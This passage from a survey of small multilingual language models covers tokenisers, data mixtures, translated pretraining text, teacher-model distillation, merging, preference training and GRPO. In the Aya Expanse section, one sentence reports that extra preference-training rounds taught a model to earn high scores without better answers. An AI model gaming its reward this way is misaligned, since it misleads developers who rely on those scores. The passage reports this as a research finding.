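where $w_i^{d}$ is the weight from the language's share of the data, $w_i^{b}$ is the weight from its group, and the division makes all the weights add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russian has 50 times as much text as Khmer, but Khmer's group weight is ten times Russian's. Russian then gets five times Khmer's place in the sample instead of 50 times.

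In a small test of the same idea, Aksenova and colleagues trained tokenisers with four vocabulary sizes on four mixtures of languages. Tokenisers trained on the most balanced mixture, with English at 20% and no language below 3%, already did well with 64,000 entries, which suggests that the mixture can matter more than the size. With 128,000 entries, they needed fewer tokens per word than GPT-4o's larger vocabulary in every language tested except English.

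### The price of a large vocabulary

Every vocabulary entry has its own list of numbers, called an embedding. In Tiny Aya, each list has 2,048 numbers, so its 262,000 entries take up about 0.5 billion parameters, or 16% of the model, leaving 2.8 billion for everything else.

A vocabulary's embeddings take up only a small share of a large model's parameters. Embedding parameters grow in proportion to a model's width, while those in its other layers grow roughly with the square of the width. The same vocabulary therefore takes up a larger share of a smaller model, which is a particular problem for small multilingual models because they need a big vocabulary more than most models do. Podolskiy and colleagues calculated that 250,000 entries would use over 30% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and took Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 instead, which uses about 18%.

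### Compute per sentence

In return, the small model saves work on every sentence. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a third of the training figure. A sentence of $W$ words at $f$ tokens per word therefore costs about

$$C_{\text{sentence}} \approx 2\,N f\,W$$

Take a 20-word Arabic sentence. One model has Tiny Aya's 3.35 billion parameters and uses 1.2 tokens per word, the figure for XGLM's similarly large vocabulary. The other is the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which uses 3.67 tokens per word:

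$$2 \times 3.35\text{B} \times 1.2 \times 20 \approx 0.16 \text{ trillion} \qquad 2 \times 13\text{B} \times 3.67 \times 20 \approx 1.9 \text{ trillion}$$

The larger model uses about 12 times as much computation. Its size accounts for a factor of 3.9 and its tokeniser for a factor of 3.1. For an English sentence, the two tokenisers produce nearly the same number of tokens, so the ratio is only a little over four. For Arabic, the ratio is about five if the larger model uses Llama 3's vocabulary. Most of the tokeniser's saving in computation therefore exists only in comparison with older models or in scripts that newer vocabularies still handle inefficiently.

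The tokeniser also determines how much text fits into a given number of tokens. Tiny Aya accepts up to 8,192 tokens of input, which is about 6,800 Arabic words at 1.2 tokens per word and about 2,200 at 3.67. A pretraining budget of a billion tokens would likewise cover about three times as much Arabic with the more efficient tokeniser.

### Whether a better tokeniser makes a better model

Lower cost does not necessarily mean better predictions. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran the most thorough controlled test, training 123 models with 54 tokenisers. In the main comparison, every model had 1.27 billion parameters and was trained on the same 31 languages and the same number of tokens, about 9 billion. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, which does not depend on the vocabulary.

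Leaving any of the 31 languages out of the tokeniser's training sample raised the model's loss in that language. Of the 25 single changes the team tried, training the tokeniser on English alone hurt performance the most. Widening the sample from the six biggest languages to all 31 lowered loss in 30 of them, and the change in English was smaller than the variation between repeat runs. Covering other languages well therefore does almost no harm to English performance, so developers of general-purpose models have little reason not to do it.

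In five tests, the team gave small languages extra weight by weighting all the non-English languages equally in the sample. The average loss of the 15 languages with the least text rose in all five. When the team reversed the usual order and gave the smallest languages the largest shares, Tamil got the largest share and had the largest rise in loss, 0.267 bits per byte. Tamil's loss still rose by 0.14 when they repeated the test without showing the model any text twice. They suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn good embeddings for so many new Tamil vocabulary entries.

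This is a reason for caution about Tiny Aya's formula, which also moves vocabulary towards smaller languages. It may not fully apply, because Tiny Aya has twice the vocabulary and trained on some 650 times as many tokens. Its makers also raised the share of small languages in the pretraining text, so the extra entries were trained on more examples. But Salamanca and colleagues judged their tokeniser by how few tokens it produced. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for how much text each model had been trained on, the link between producing fewer tokens and having lower loss was statistically significant under only one of four methods. Tiny Aya's low token counts are therefore weak evidence that it predicts text better, though they are good evidence that it takes less compute to run.

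The approach may help most when someone adds languages later. Tiny Aya's formula comes from *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All* (Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2025). Their broad tokeniser raised win rates by up to 5% when they adapted a model to languages that neither the tokeniser nor the pretraining had covered, with little loss in most of the original languages.

A small model can also do well with a poor tokeniser. TransWebLLM uses Llama 2's vocabulary, which splits each Arabic word into an average of 3.67 tokens. It still averaged 39.3% on Arabic tests, against 37.3% for a version of Google's Gemma with twice as many parameters and a far larger vocabulary. The inefficient tokeniser increased the compute needed but did not lower accuracy.

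### How much of each language

Web text is as lopsided in pretraining as it is in a tokeniser's sample. The usual remedy is temperature sampling. If $p_l$ is language $l$'s share of the available text, its share of the training text becomes

$$q_l = \frac{p_l^{1/t}}{\sum_{k} p_k^{1/t}}$$

At $t = 1$ the distribution stays the same, and higher values flatten it. A language with 100 times as much text as another gets 100 times the share at $t = 1$, about 25 times at $t = 1.43$ and 4 times at $t = 3.33$.

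Podolskiy and colleagues tried these settings on models that they trained on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They also tried UniMax, which divides training evenly between languages but limits how often any text can repeat, here to six passes. The table converts their results into changes in loss compared with proportional sampling, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Sampling | English | Russian | Arabic | Telugu |
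|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, $t = 1.43$ | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Temperature, $t = 3.33$ | +0.13 | +0.06 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| UniMax | +0.16 | +0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The milder temperature seems a good compromise, since it gives Telugu nearly half the improvement of the stronger one with about a tenth of the harm to English. The Gamayun team nevertheless kept proportional sampling because their priorities were English and Russian. Salamanca and colleagues wanted even performance across 70 languages, so they raised the share of rare ones, using the same language groups as for the tokeniser.

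The supply of text limits how far this can go. Dividing Tiny Aya's 6 trillion tokens equally would give each language about 86 billion. Swahili's 770 million tokens in the ATLAS collection would have to be repeated more than 100 times to reach that amount. ATLAS discounts repeated text at a rate $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, ten passes over a text would help about as much as one pass over seven times as much text, and no number of passes would help more than 11 times as much text would. In Longpre and colleagues' Hindi and Swahili runs, each further improvement took more and more compute once the text began to repeat.

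### Cleaning the text and ordering it

Web text also tends to be of lower quality outside English because the tools that extract and filter pages work less well in other languages. Salamanca and colleagues removed pages in the wrong language, damaged text, duplicates and low-quality pages. Podolskiy and colleagues started from mC4, an older web collection, and found it full of adverts, stub pages and leftover web code. For Russian, they had a language model grade about 300,000 documents, then used the grades to train a small, fast classifier that could filter the rest.

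The team also ran a test that hints at how much text quality matters, mixing the same English text with growing amounts of either Russian or Chinese from mC4. More Russian kept improving the model's Russian. Past a certain point, more Chinese hardly improved its Chinese, while its English suffered more than it had with Russian. The team mostly attributes this to the quality of the Chinese text. That is plausible, but Chinese also differs from English more than Russian does, and the test can't separate the two explanations. Comparing filtered and unfiltered text in the same language would be a cleaner test of quality.

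The order of the text matters too. The Gamayun team began with a mixture that was about 37% English, then raised English to about 70% later in training and cut the share of mC4 from 64% to 16%. A comparison model trained on over 70% English from the start scored higher on English tests at first. After the switch, the two-stage model matched it in English and stayed ahead in the other languages. Foroutan and colleagues had found that adding English does little harm to other languages as long as their text is not cut, and the Gamayun result suggests that adding good English text late in training can even help them.

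Many developers now save their best text for a final phase of training, called cooldown or annealing, in which the adjustments to the model get smaller and smaller. For the last tenth of MiniLingua's training, Aksenova and colleagues used a mixture that was 30% carefully chosen text, such as news, books and encyclopaedias. Salamanca and colleagues increased the share of their best sources and added instruction-style examples, with both covering all 70 languages. To choose their mixtures, they trained test models on 200 billion tokens and gave some of them a cooldown of 40 billion.

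This phase can change test scores substantially. Gamayun's score on English MMLU rose from 29.0%, barely above guessing, to 43.9% after its makers added instruction data to pretraining. Podolskiy and colleagues argue that small models often contain knowledge that such tests miss, because the models haven't learned to answer with the letter of the right option. If so, when only one of two models has had practice with this format, the difference in their scores partly reflects that practice. This applies to focused and general-purpose models alike, and is a good reason to distrust a narrow win on a multiple-choice test.

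### Machine-translated text

Translation can ease the shortage of text that repetition can't fix. Wang and colleagues translated about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational English web pages, into nine languages with NLLB-200, an open translation model for 200 languages. They used a version with only 1.3 billion parameters and translated one sentence at a time, without trying to keep each document consistent. Each language took at most a week on a single chip. This produced more than 100 billion tokens in each language, including Swahili and Welsh. The Swahili text is over 100 times larger than what the ATLAS collection holds for that language.

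They trained TransWebLLM on the English originals and the translations, then compared it with other models on tests of understanding and common-sense reasoning:

| Model | Parameters | Swahili | Welsh | Arabic | French | Average of nine non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 1.3B | 44.4% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 46.1% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3B | 38.3% | 31.8% | 34.8% | 44.1% | 40.4% |
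| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 38.0% | 31.8% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma | 2.6B | 40.2% | 32.3% | 37.3% | 49.8% | 43.8% |

Here a focused model matches a general-purpose one twice its size, on average. It does clearly better in Swahili and Welsh but worse in French, Spanish, German and Russian. We would expect this if the larger model had too little pretraining text only in the smaller languages.

The choice of translator seemed to make little difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in four languages using Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which translated longer passages, and the average score was 47.2%, compared with 46.7% with the original translator.

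There is no comparison with a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary web text. FineWeb-Edu is unusually well suited to school-style questions, so some of the gain may come from the subject matter rather than the language. Many of the tests are translated from English, which may also raise the scores of a model trained on translated English.

Two tests that people wrote in the target language support that suspicion. On French grammar and vocabulary, TransWebLLM averaged 65.1%, lower than all seven models it was compared with. COPAL-ID consists of two-choice questions that Indonesian speakers wrote about everyday life in Indonesia, and TransWebLLM scored 48.8% on it, no better than guessing. The model apparently learned facts and reasoning from translated web pages, but not natural French or much about Indonesia.

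Adding a small amount of real text fixed much of this. Wang and colleagues trained the model on another 90 billion tokens, half of them from ordinary web pages in the ten languages. Its French score rose to 74.8% and its Indonesian score to 57.6%. It still trailed CroissantLLM, a French-English model of the same size, which scored 79.0% in French. It also trailed Sailor2, a slightly smaller model for South-East Asia, which scored 62.6% on COPAL-ID.

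The last step added code, question-and-answer data and multiple-choice questions that a model had written from English web pages. On a translated version of MMLU, the average over nine languages rose from 26.5% to 32.3%, and Swahili rose from 26.5% to 31.1%, slightly above Gemma's 30.9%. So practice with the multiple-choice format in English carries over to other languages. Qwen2.5 averaged 47.3% on the same test, so a gap of 15 points remained.

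Translated text depends on a translation model that already handles the language, so training on it partly passes on what that model learned. A developer of a large model could add the same text, which would probably shrink the small model's advantage in Swahili.

### How Gamayun and MiniLingua turned out

Podolskiy and colleagues compared Gamayun with models of about its own size, so their results do not bear directly on whether focus can replace parameters. What they show is how far it can replace training volume. Average scores on each language's tests, with the pretraining tokens of each model, were:

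| Language | Gamayun (2.5T) | Qwen2.5 (18T) | Qwen3 (36T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 53.2 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| Bulgarian | 48.4 | 41.7 | 45.7 |
| Arabic | 57.2 | 53.7 | 49.6 |
| Russian | 50.7 | 49.8 | 48.1 |
| German | 55.2 | 55.7 | 49.9 |
| Thai | 47.3 | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| Chinese | 55.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 |

Gamayun matches or beats Qwen2.5 in five of these seven languages with about a seventh of the training text. Some of that may be because it came out more than a year later. It is well behind in Chinese and Thai even though both are on its list of 12 languages, so listing a language doesn't guarantee that the model will be competitive in it. Alibaba presumably has far better Chinese text than mC4 offers.

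Gamayun is also weaker than Qwen2.5 on school and professional knowledge. On MMLU, Gamayun scored 43.3% in Spanish and 46.4% in English, while Qwen2.5 scored 49.7% and 59.7%. Gamayun's developers attribute the gap to the Qwen models' extra training, especially in science and mathematics.

The results for MiniLingua are more mixed. Aksenova and colleagues used about 75,000 chip-hours to train it, compared with 500,000 for EuroLLM-1.7B, a larger model with a similar purpose. Before instruction tuning, both models scored about the 25% expected from random guessing on two four-option tests. On a reading test and translated MMLU, MiniLingua scored 23% and 24%, and EuroLLM scored 25% on both.

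After instruction tuning, MiniLingua did much better at producing text than at choosing answers. On COMET, an automatic translation score, it got 0.68 from English into its other languages, while Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 got about 0.49, largely because they often answered in English. On sorting texts by topic, MiniLingua scored 15%, while Gemma 3 scored 56% and SmolLM2 scored 61%. MiniLingua's developers attribute much of that gap to the format of its answers. Their careful choice of languages produced a model that reliably writes in the right language, which is useful, but it can't compete on understanding.

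### Starting afresh or continuing from an existing model

All four of these groups trained a new model from scratch. Continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on text in the target language, takes less compute. Longpre and colleagues compared the two methods in eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. For each language, they trained one model from scratch on text in that language alone, and another on the same text starting from a model they had already trained on many languages.

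The model that continued from earlier training led at first in every language, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Continuing is therefore the better use of compute for training runs shorter than that range, and starting from scratch is better for longer ones. Longpre and colleagues don't have an explanation for the differences between languages.

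They also fitted a rule for other model sizes: compute at the crossing grows as $N^{1.65}$. Since compute is $6ND$, the number of tokens at the crossing, $D$, grows as $N^{0.65}$. The paper prints two different constants for the rule, so scaling from the measured range is safer. The crossing would then fall at roughly 90 to 180 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and 350 to 700 billion for one with 8 billion.

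Most languages have too little text for a fresh single-language model to catch up with one built on an existing model, unless the text is heavily repeated. The ATLAS collection has enough French for a 2-billion-parameter model to catch up, but far too little Hindi or Swahili. The point at which the fresh model catches up also depends on the existing model. A developer today can start from something like Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and that would probably push the point much later. This evidence doesn't cover Tiny Aya's case, where one fresh model serves 70 languages that share 6 trillion tokens.

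Another reason to train a new model is that its vocabulary can be made for its languages. An existing model comes with its own vocabulary, which is risky to replace. Podolskiy and colleagues also argue that adapted models learn little about local culture. They wrote 5,000 multiple-choice questions about Russian proverbs, songs, films and memes. Gamayun scored 35.2%, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each scored 32.0%. Other groups had adapted four models from Qwen or Llama for Russian. These scored at most one percentage point higher than the models they came from, and one of them scored three points lower.

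This is weaker evidence against continued pretraining than it looks, because most of those adaptations were fine-tuned on example requests and answers, with far less Russian text than Gamayun was trained on. Gamayun's makers also wrote the test, and the best score on it is only ten points above guessing. TransWebLLM's score on the Indonesian questions jumped after it was trained on 45 billion tokens of web text in ten languages, which suggests that continued pretraining can teach local knowledge if the text contains it.

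The main risk of continuing to train a model on new material is that its English will get worse. Training on new material alone tends to erode what a model learned before, so developers usually keep some of the old text in the mixture. Wang and colleagues did so when they added real web text to TransWebLLM, making English a tenth of the text, the same share as each of the other nine languages. Its average on English tests fell 0.12 points, from 56.30% to 56.18%, while the other languages gained 0.94 points on average. This loss is small, but TransWebLLM's English was modest to begin with, and the mixture still included English. Longpre and colleagues continued training on the target language alone, which should do the most damage to English, but they reported no figure for English.

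## Instruction tuning and help from larger models

Instruction tuning can focus a small model on particular languages with little computing time. Salamanca and colleagues report that tuning Tiny Aya took less than a day on 16 chips. Getting the examples is harder. There are few collections of requests with good answers outside English, so developers use larger models to produce most of the examples, which makes the small model depend on large ones.

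### From an English prompt to a regional model

Salamanca and colleagues began with existing datasets and used translation to fill in the missing languages. For each language, they used automatic quality scores to choose between two translation systems, a version of Cohere's Command A and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They wrapped every prompt in tags because a model asked to translate a prompt may respond to it instead. If the original answer was good, they translated that too. Otherwise, they translated only the prompt and had larger models write a new answer in the target language.

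Translated prompts tend to sound stiff, and they still cover the topics English speakers ask about. So for some of the conversational data, the team had a large model rewrite the prompts in three ways: to sound natural, to fit the local culture, and to be harder. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues illustrate this in *The Art of Asking* (2025) with a prompt about Thanksgiving food. The natural German version uses the word "Erntedankfest", and the answer lists German dishes instead of American ones. The cultural version asks about Christmas in Germany, and the harder version asks for a shopping list for the side dishes.

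Mora and colleagues also tested the rewriting separately. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model several times, with about half the examples from prompts in 12 European languages. Google's Gemma 3 27B rewrote the prompts and wrote all the answers, so the teacher was the same throughout. It made both the cultural and the harder versions from the natural-sounding prompts.

| Prompts | Average answer length (characters) | Translated MMLU | School mathematics | Win rate against plain translation |
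|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 2,451 | 52.5% | 56.2% | – |
| Natural | 2,490 | 53.1% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| Cultural | 2,352 | 57.9% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Harder | 5,322 | 54.5% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Half cultural, half harder | 3,873 | 57.2% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

Making prompts sound natural hardly changed accuracy, though a judge model chose the resulting answers somewhat more often. Making prompts harder doubled the length of the answers, so part of the benefit may come from having more text to train on. Longer answers can't explain the gains from cultural rewriting, which made the answers slightly shorter. Local references seem an unlikely reason for a ten-point gain in arithmetic, so the rewriting may have improved the prompts in other ways too.

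For some of Tiny Aya's datasets, three teachers then answered each prompt: Gemma 3 27B, Command A and DeepSeek-V3. The usual way to use several answers is to keep the best one. If $x$ is the prompt, $Y$ the set of answers and $S$ a scoring model, the training example is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in Y} S(x, y)$$

Tiny Aya's makers used fusion instead. A judge model $F$, here Command A, reads all the answers and writes a new one from their best parts:

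$$y^* = F(x, Y)$$

A fused answer can be better than any of the originals, for instance by combining one teacher's facts with another's phrasing.

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, compared choosing the best answer with fusing several, using the same answers from five teachers. The student was an instruction-tuned model with 111 billion parameters. On difficult open-ended prompts, its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 22.8% before further tuning, 43.8% after tuning on the best single answers, and 46.3% after tuning on fused answers. The corresponding scores on a 100-point automatic translation measure were 82.0, 83.0 and 83.8. Most of the improvement in open-ended answers therefore came from having strong teachers, and fusion added a little more. *HERIT* (2026), a study of translating historical Korean documents into English, also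 found that fusing candidate translations worked better than choosing one.

The evidence is weaker for small student models. When Khairi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter student, twice the size of Tiny Aya, fusion still helped with translation but not with open-ended answers.

Salamanca and colleagues next tuned four versions of Tiny Aya. The global version used data from every region. The other three focused on Europe, West Asia and Asia-Pacific; on Europe, West Asia and Africa; and on South Asia. The data for all four also included English and code. The team then trained the global version briefly on its name, its list of languages and safe behaviour.

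Regional tuning can make a model less safe and less reliable at following instructions. To limit this, the team merged each regional version with the global one. Both have the same architecture and vocabulary, so their parameters correspond one to one. In the simplest form of merging, each parameter of the new model is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{regional}}$$

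A higher $\alpha$ keeps more of the regional model. Salamanca and colleagues tried several weights and two more complicated formulas, then kept the merged model that did best on the region's languages without losing safety. This required no further training.

In translation from English, the merged regional models beat the global one by an average of 1.7 chrF points in African languages and 5.5 in South Asian ones. These figures combine the effects of regional tuning and merging. Merging on its own made all the regional models safer, but they remained slightly less safe than the global model. In the worst of the ten languages tested, the global model responded safely to 87% of harmful requests and the regional models to 78–83%.

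### Selection, preferences and merging in Aya Expanse

Several of these ideas come from Aya Expanse, a pair of models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters that the same research group released in 2024 for 23 languages. In *Multilingual Arbitration*, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2025) argue for using several teachers because no single model is the best in every language, and a student that learns from only one also picks up its biases. In *Aya Expanse*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained teachers for different groups of languages, had all of them answer each prompt, and kept the answer that a scoring model rated highest.

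After that came preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Dang and colleagues used a method called direct preference optimisation. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its standard loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

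Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is that probability before preference training, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

The first pairs consisted of the teachers' highest- and lowest-rated answers. The team then had the student write several answers, ranked them with the scoring model and trained it on the new pairs. They did this three times. Further rounds brought little improvement and sometimes taught the model to earn high scores without giving better answers. In earlier work on multilingual preferences, the team had a strong model write answers directly in the target language and paired them with a weaker model's answers translated from English. This taught the student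 to avoid awkward translated phrasing.

Dang and colleagues measured the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B after each training stage. It was 48.2% after instruction tuning, then rose 5.1 points after merging and another 7.1 points after preference training, to 60.4%. They credit teacher selection with the instruction-tuned model's 9.1-point gain over the older Aya 23 model, which won 39.1% of the time. But the newer model also had a newer base model and other changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teacher selection.

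Developers can also apply all of these techniques to large models. Merging brought gains up to three times larger in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one. Using the same methods on a large general-purpose model could therefore widen its lead over smaller models.

### The same data in five languages or one

The clearest test of whether the language of the tuning data matters is the *Multi-SFT* comparison of nine base models, each tuned once on multilingual examples and once on the English originals. The team's multilingual collection has about 503,000 examples in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, with 31% of them in English. The average scores were:

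| Base model | Multilingual tests: five-language tuning | Multilingual tests: English tuning | English tests: five-language tuning | English tests: English tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 37.0 | 36.5 | 29.1 | 33.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 59.1 | 54.2 | 57.2 | 54.5 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 62.4 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.4 | 42.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.0 | 46.6 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
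| OLMo 2 32B | 55.4 | 54.5 | 60.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.1 | 52.7 | 50.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.2 | 60.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.2 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 69.4 |

For seven of the nine models, five-language tuning gave better results on the multilingual tests and English tuning gave better results on the English tests, but the margins were small. On average across all nine models, five-language tuning scored 1.9 points higher on the multilingual tests and 2.5 points lower on the English ones.

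Those averages include two large differences that probably have little to do with language. On a multilingual safety test, the five-language versions scored an average of 15.5 points higher. Besides translating the original answers, the team had replaced many of them. One source dataset had paired harmful requests with harmful answers, which the team changed to refusals. If the English versions were trained on the original answers, the safety gap reflects what the answers said rather than their language. Without the safety test, five-language tuning gives a higher average for only three of the nine models.

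The other large difference favors English tuning. On XQuAD, a question-answering test, the five-language versions scored 12 points lower in languages other than English and nearly 11 points lower in English. Since the drop in English was almost as large, the likely cause is a change in how the models answered. The test rewards overlap with a short reference answer, so wordier answers would lose points. With both tests left out, five-language tuning does better for eight of the nine models. Leaving out XQuAD also cuts English tuning's advantage on the English tests from 2.5 points to about half a point.

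Tuning in the right languages seems to give a real but small gain, at least in these well-resourced European languages. The same results allow a rough comparison with the gain from using a larger model. EuroLLM 9B with five-language tuning scored 59.1 on the multilingual tests, close to the English-tuned 22B model's 59.4, but without the safety test the larger model led by 62.4 to 59.5. Qwen3 1.7B with five-language tuning scored more than eight points below the English-tuned Qwen3 8B.

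### How much multilingual tuning a model needs

An influential early view was that instruction tuning needs very little multilingual data. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on about 4,640 examples of requests and answers. They replaced 1% of the English examples with translations, 40 in total across 11 languages, or fewer than four each. Answers in those languages improved substantially, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model. In a second experiment, answers also improved in languages that were not in the tuning data.

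Adding languages to the tuning data helped only up to a point. Shaham and colleagues tested models on languages missing from the tuning data and compared each with a model tuned entirely in the test language, using a score where 50 meant that the two were equally good. Scores rose to almost 50 as the tuning data went from one language to four, then levelled off. *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) found that, for the same computation, one model tuned on several languages was as good as or better than a separate model for each.

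Later results favour tuning on more languages. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, ran 220 tuning experiments on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The models learned either school mathematics or how to call software tools in the correct format, from data in one to ten languages. Adding the test language to English-only data raised accuracy by a median of 8.4 points in mathematics and 9.3 in tool use. Adding a different language still helped, by 1.6 and 3.4 points. As the team added more languages, performance levelled off in high-resource languages but kept improving in low-resource ones.

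The two studies conflict less than they seem to. PaLM 2-S had already been trained on text in hundreds of languages, and Shaham and colleagues tested it in languages that were among the 50 most common in that data. The model mainly had to learn to behave like an assistant, which took only a few examples. Dhaliwal and colleagues tested whether answers were exactly right, which depends more on the model's ability in the language tested.

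The two studies also differ in how they handled the English examples. Shaham and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so every new example in another language replaced an English one, and performance in English got worse as the share of other languages grew. Dhaliwal and colleagues kept all the English examples and added translations of them, and performance in English improved slightly. But their ten-language mixture had ten times as many examples as the English-only one, so some of the improvement may come from more training.

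Even so, a diverse mixture didn't fully replace examples in the test language. In their two largest models, nine-language mixtures that left out a high-resource test language always did at least as well as mixtures of English and that language. For low-resource test languages, this was true in only 62.5% of cases.

Dhaliwal and colleagues also fitted a regression to all their results, which makes it possible to express tuning gains as model size. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 30.2 points in accuracy, and having the test language in the tuning data went with a rise of 8.9. The equivalent increase in size is therefore

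$$10^{\,8.9/30.2} \approx 2.0$$

Going from one tuning language to ten added another 3.6 points, making the total gain equivalent to using a model about 2.6 times larger. This equivalence is inferred from the paper's coefficients, not reported in the paper, and it averages over two narrow tasks. It also assumes that the larger model is tuned only in English, though its developer could use the same translated examples.

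Very small models may not be able to use so much variety. In tool use, the smallest Qwen3 model improved until its data covered four or five languages and then got slightly worse. The larger models did not decline.

### Reinforcement learning and the language of reasoning

Many models now go through another stage of training, in which they learn by trial and error instead of from example answers. In one version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This doesn't require a teacher to write answers, but it does require problems whose answers a program can check.

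*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of this method with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and problems in 11 languages. The models made eight attempts at each problem. A correct answer earned one point, with up to half a point more for using the right format and another half for reasoning in a chosen language, which was English in some runs and the language of the problem in others.

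On problems in languages they had trained on, models scored higher when they reasoned in English than in the user's language, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The gap was small in French, German, Chinese and Japanese, and much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Earlier studies had found losses of ten points or more when models reasoned in the user's language, so direct training seems to remove much of that loss. A user who wants to follow the reasoning may find the remaining loss acceptable. The comparison leaves out cases where a model almost never used the target language to begin with, because there was then nothing to reward.

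The language of the problems can be chosen separately from the language of reasoning, and using the target language for the problems did help. With English reasoning throughout, training on Swahili problems raised scores on Swahili puzzles of the same kinds by 32.2 points, compared with 17.3 points for training on English problems. In French, training on Spanish problems raised scores by 24.6 points, nearly as much as the 25.6 points from training on French ones.

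After some of this training, the Qwen3 models that had already been instruction-tuned scored 12 to 16 points lower on hard mathematics in the language they had just trained on, averaged over the 11 languages. Training on English problems mostly avoided the loss. Dobler and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so the results for individual models and languages are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer who wants a small model to reason well in Swahili should train it on Swahili problems while also preserving its English.

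### How much credit belongs to the teachers

Tiny Aya learned from much larger models. Gemma 3 27B has eight times as many parameters, Command A has 33 times as many, and DeepSeek-V3 is larger still. These models translated, rewrote, and answered its training prompts. Salamanca and colleagues also credit Command A, which was instructed to write only safe and helpful answers, with passing on its safety standards to Tiny Aya.

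This limits what Tiny Aya's results can show. If a small model matches a large one after learning from large models, the match shows that some of a large model's skill fits into far fewer parameters, which matters a great deal for running models on phones. It doesn't show that a small model could have acquired the skill without a large model's help.

General-purpose small models get the same kind of help, though. As Salamanca and colleagues point out, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B both learned from larger models in their own families, and SmolLM3's developers used answers from Qwen3-32B. Tiny Aya's use of teachers therefore doesn't make its comparisons with these models unfair, although the quality of the teaching may differ. The objection matters more when Tiny Aya is compared with a large model, especially one related to a teacher.

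Teacher models also don't explain all of the benefit of language focus. XGLM beat a GPT-3 model of similar size in 2021 without any instruction tuning. In Mora and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 27B was the teacher for every version of the student, and better prompts still raised the score on translated MMLU by about five points. Both results compare models of equal or nearly equal size, so they support language focus but don't show that it can make up for a large difference in parameters.

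A student can also surpass its teachers. Khairi and colleagues' student beat Command A, the model that fused its training answers, by 3.5 points on questions about geography. But that student had 111 billion parameters, the same as Command A, and had trained on questions from the same dataset. A small student that beat all its teachers across many languages would be much stronger evidence that language focus can replace size.

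Teachers are also least reliable in the languages where a small multilingual model most needs them. Command A officially supports 23 languages, but it was used to combine answers for a model that covers 70. It can still be useful in other languages, since Khairi and colleagues' student improved on the geography questions in Swahili and Thai, which Command A doesn't support. The translation system Mora and colleagues used was excellent in German, Spanish and Czech but much poorer in Latvian, Basque and Welsh, so the prompts in the last three were worse before any teacher answered them.

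## Translation

Small models have done better against large ones in translation than in most other tasks. The source text supplies the content, so the model has to recall few facts, and limited factual knowledge is a small model's main weakness. Developers can also train models directly on translation using parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations.

A small translation model can match a much larger general-purpose one. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) describes models with 60.6 million parameters, one for each direction, trained from scratch on up to 5 million sentence pairs. From English into Esperanto, the small model scored 55.1 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta with about 130 times as many parameters, scored 55.4. Across six directions between Esperanto and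 English, Spanish or Catalan, the small models scored higher in three and Llama scored higher in the other three. Each small model can only translate one language into one other, so the harder question is how much of this parameter efficiency remains when a model has to cover many languages.

### Omnilingual MT against a 70-billion-parameter model

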